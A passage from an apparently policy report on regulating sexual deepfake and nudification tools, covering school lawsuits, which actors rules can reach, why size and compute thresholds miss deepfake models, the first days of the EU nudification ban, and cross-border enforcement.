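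The search also found 26 members in records that remained in Google's index after the sites had gone offline, for example because the police had seized them. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines automatically remove all results for a seized address. This would cost them little and would spare victims from seeing their names beside the title of a pornographic page, though it wouldn't affect tools that are still online.

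### Individual users

If someone makes a sexual deepfake with a hosted service, the police can use the service's logs. Otherwise they may find evidence on a phone after a victim complains. A careful user who runs a model at home and shares nothing leaves no such trail, but also does less harm than someone who sends the picture to a whole school.

Many users of deepfake tools are children, and their victims may find it easier to sue a school than a toolmaker. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* describes a lawsuit over hundreds of sexual deepfakes that male students allegedly made of at least 59 girls. The girls and their parents sued the private school and several unnamed AI companies. The school was easy to identify and had a duty to its pupils, but the plaintiffs may not have known which companies' tools the boys had used.

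The table summarises what rules can demand of each group. The last column is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Actor | What a rule can demand | Main sources of pressure | How the actor can avoid it | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed developers | Consent checks, filters, logs, outside tests, withdrawal of features | Market access, fines, lawsuits | Go to court, delay, fix only one product | Strong |
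| Open-weight developers at home | Tests and data filtering before release | Fines, liability | Blame later modifiers, move abroad | Strong before release, weak afterwards |
| Open-weight developers abroad | The same, as a condition of doing business | Local sales and assets | Leave the market, publish elsewhere | Moderate for Alibaba and Tencent, weak for small developers |
| Model-hosting platforms | Removal of abusive tools, tests of hosted models, blocks on known copies | Payment processors, liability after a complaint | Act only on individual complaints | Strong for large hosts |
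| Anonymous modifiers | No making or supplying of abusive models | Criminal law, account bans | New accounts, other hosts | Weak |
| App operators | Closure, deletion of images, damages | Web addresses, payments, app stores, advertising, search | Offshore companies, new addresses | Weak directly, moderate through suppliers |
| Individual users | No making or sharing of deepfakes | Criminal law, school discipline | Run models at home | Moderate if they use hosted services or share images, otherwise weak |

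### Why size thresholds miss the target

Some AI laws apply only to models above a certain size, measured by the number of parameters or the computing power used in training. Size limits spare small developers and make sense for dangers that only very capable models pose. They don't work for sexual deepfakes, because people make these with models below NTIA's limit of ten billion parameters. NTIA gives the example of Stable Diffusion 3, which came in versions with 800 million to eight billion parameters.

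Computing thresholds miss these models by even more. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The open voice-cloning model F5-TTS needed eight Nvidia A100 processors for a little over a week. Each can perform at most about 3 × 10^14 calculations per second, and a week has about 600,000 seconds, so the total was roughly

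8 × (3 × 10^14) × 600,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^21.

The threshold is about 7,000 times higher. Making an adapter takes far less computing still.

The largest open video models now exceed NTIA's figure. Tencent's HunyuanVideo has 13 billion parameters, so a limit of ten billion would cover it, but a developer could publish a version with nine billion instead. Lowering the limit enough to cover F5-TTS, which has 336 million parameters, would also cover thousands of language models that can't generate a face or a voice.

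A rule can instead depend on a tool's purpose, as Britain's offences, Tennessee's voice law and GitHub's policy do. Such a rule applies to tools of any size, so it covers even a tiny adapter made to undress a particular actress in images, without restricting almost any lawful software. Its weakness is that developers can disguise a tool's purpose, or sincerely build it for something else. A purpose rule would not have stopped Grok from undressing people in images, because xAI offered it as a general assistant.

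A third kind of rule depends on what a tool can do. A regulator could check this with a test like the one AI Forensics built for Hugging Face's Spaces. Such a test would work for a model of any size and would have flagged Grok. But many good image editors would fail it, and most good voice models can copy a voice, so a rule based on capability alone would ban a lot of useful software. The rule needs a second condition, such as weak safeguards.

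Criminal penalties for app operators and people who modify models can fairly depend on a tool's purpose, because it shows what they intended. Duties on developers and large hosts are better based on what a tool can do, since these organisations can run tests and fix the problems they find. The EU ban combines both approaches. If legislators want to spare small organisations the cost of testing, the number of users or downloads would be a better threshold than the number of parameters, because it is more closely related to the harm a tool could do.

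### The first days of the EU ban

On the morning the EU's ban on AI nudification took effect, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most visited nudification sites in Germany and Italy. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This fits the expectation that a ban first affects operators inside the EU, but one site is very little evidence, and it may have closed for another reason.

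The sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide. An operator that blocked EU visitors would lose about a sixth of its traffic, which is significant but perhaps not enough to make it change a product it can still sell everywhere else.

The sites' main response to the law seems to be a checkbox or warning that asks users to confirm consent. Mantzarlis couldn't establish whether any site prevented abuse, because the test picture didn't show a real person and the ban protects only identifiable people. A site could in theory refuse photographs of real people who hadn't consented, but nothing suggests that these sites can identify such photographs. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full access to how a site processes photographs or a legal way to test it with donated pictures.

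National authorities do most of the enforcement. In Germany, this has been the job of the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, since the summer. Köver reports that it has received more than 40 new posts for all its work under the AI Act. Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, set up its AI Office only five months before the ban. According to the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026), Austria still hadn't named an authority on the day the ban began, although the AI Act's deadline was August 2025.

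The Commission's AI Office coordinates the national authorities and supervises some systems itself, broadly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those that form part of a very large platform. Grok would probably fall to the AI Office on both grounds. A small nudification site that runs somebody else's model would fall to a national authority, although operators of such sites are the hardest to find and the national authorities have the fewest staff.

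The European Commission says that people can complain to the competent authority or enforce the ban directly in court, and it has opened an online complaint tool for systems within the AI Office's remit. Victims who sue must still be able to find the defendant.

On the first day, the Commission also sent formal questions to the Apple App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act. It asked whether they had assessed the risk of spreading nudification apps, and what they were doing to keep users, including minors, from downloading illegal ones. These requests can lead to a formal investigation, though they don't accuse the companies of breaking the law. They are also the quickest way to affect a site in the British Virgin Islands, because Apple, Google and Meta have to answer the Commission, while the site's owner may ignore it.

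It is too early to call the ban a failure. An authority normally has to identify a provider and hear its side before imposing a fine, which takes much longer than a few days. If the authority can't find the provider, EU product safety law allows it, as a last resort in serious cases, to have internet companies restrict access to the site. The ban will be better judged by whether authorities use that power against the nine sites than by whether the sites were online on its first morning.

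### When the model comes from another country

NTIA warned in 2024 that American limits on publishing model weights would not remove the risks unless other countries with capable developers adopted similar limits. That problem has grown since, because Alibaba's and Tencent's models are now among the open video models most prominent in sexual communities. If the United States or the EU stopped only its own developers from publishing, users could download a Chinese model instead, and most of the burden would fall on domestic developers.

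Rules on hosting and use are less vulnerable to this. A German authority can act against an app offered in Germany whether its model was developed in China or Germany. Chinese developers also publish their weights on Hugging Face, which has an American owner, so American or European rules for hosts can limit how those weights spread without the Chinese government's help. The limit would be imperfect because Alibaba runs its own hosting site, ModelScope, and people anywhere can share copies they already have. But Western users would have to look harder for the weights, and app operators could no longer conveniently run the model through a mainstream service.

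The Chinese government could regulate Alibaba and Tencent more directly than anyone else could, but its rules on deepfake services don't restrict the model weights these companies publish for foreign users. No international agreement appears to require any country to restrict the release of model weights.

Coordination is further advanced among police forces. One example is the joint American, French and Italian case in June. The US Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) describes another, the October seizure of two sites that spread CSAM and nonconsensual intimate images. The October case concerned stolen images rather than deepfakes, but police can cooperate in the same way on both. This cooperation works best where the countries involved already criminalise the conduct, which is one reason for them to adopt similar offences.

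Takedown rules have also begun to converge. Shultz and colleagues point out that American and British rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. A platform that has built a system for those two large markets could extend it to the EU at little cost.

Something similar might be possible for tools, even without China. If the United States, Britain and the EU required large hosts to run the same tests and share lists of removed files, a developer in any country would have to pass those tests to reach the main Western platforms. The three disagree about general image models, and American free speech law would limit what the US government could require. An agreement covering only tools made for nudification would be easier to reach, since Britain and the EU already ban supplying them and several American states have acted against them.
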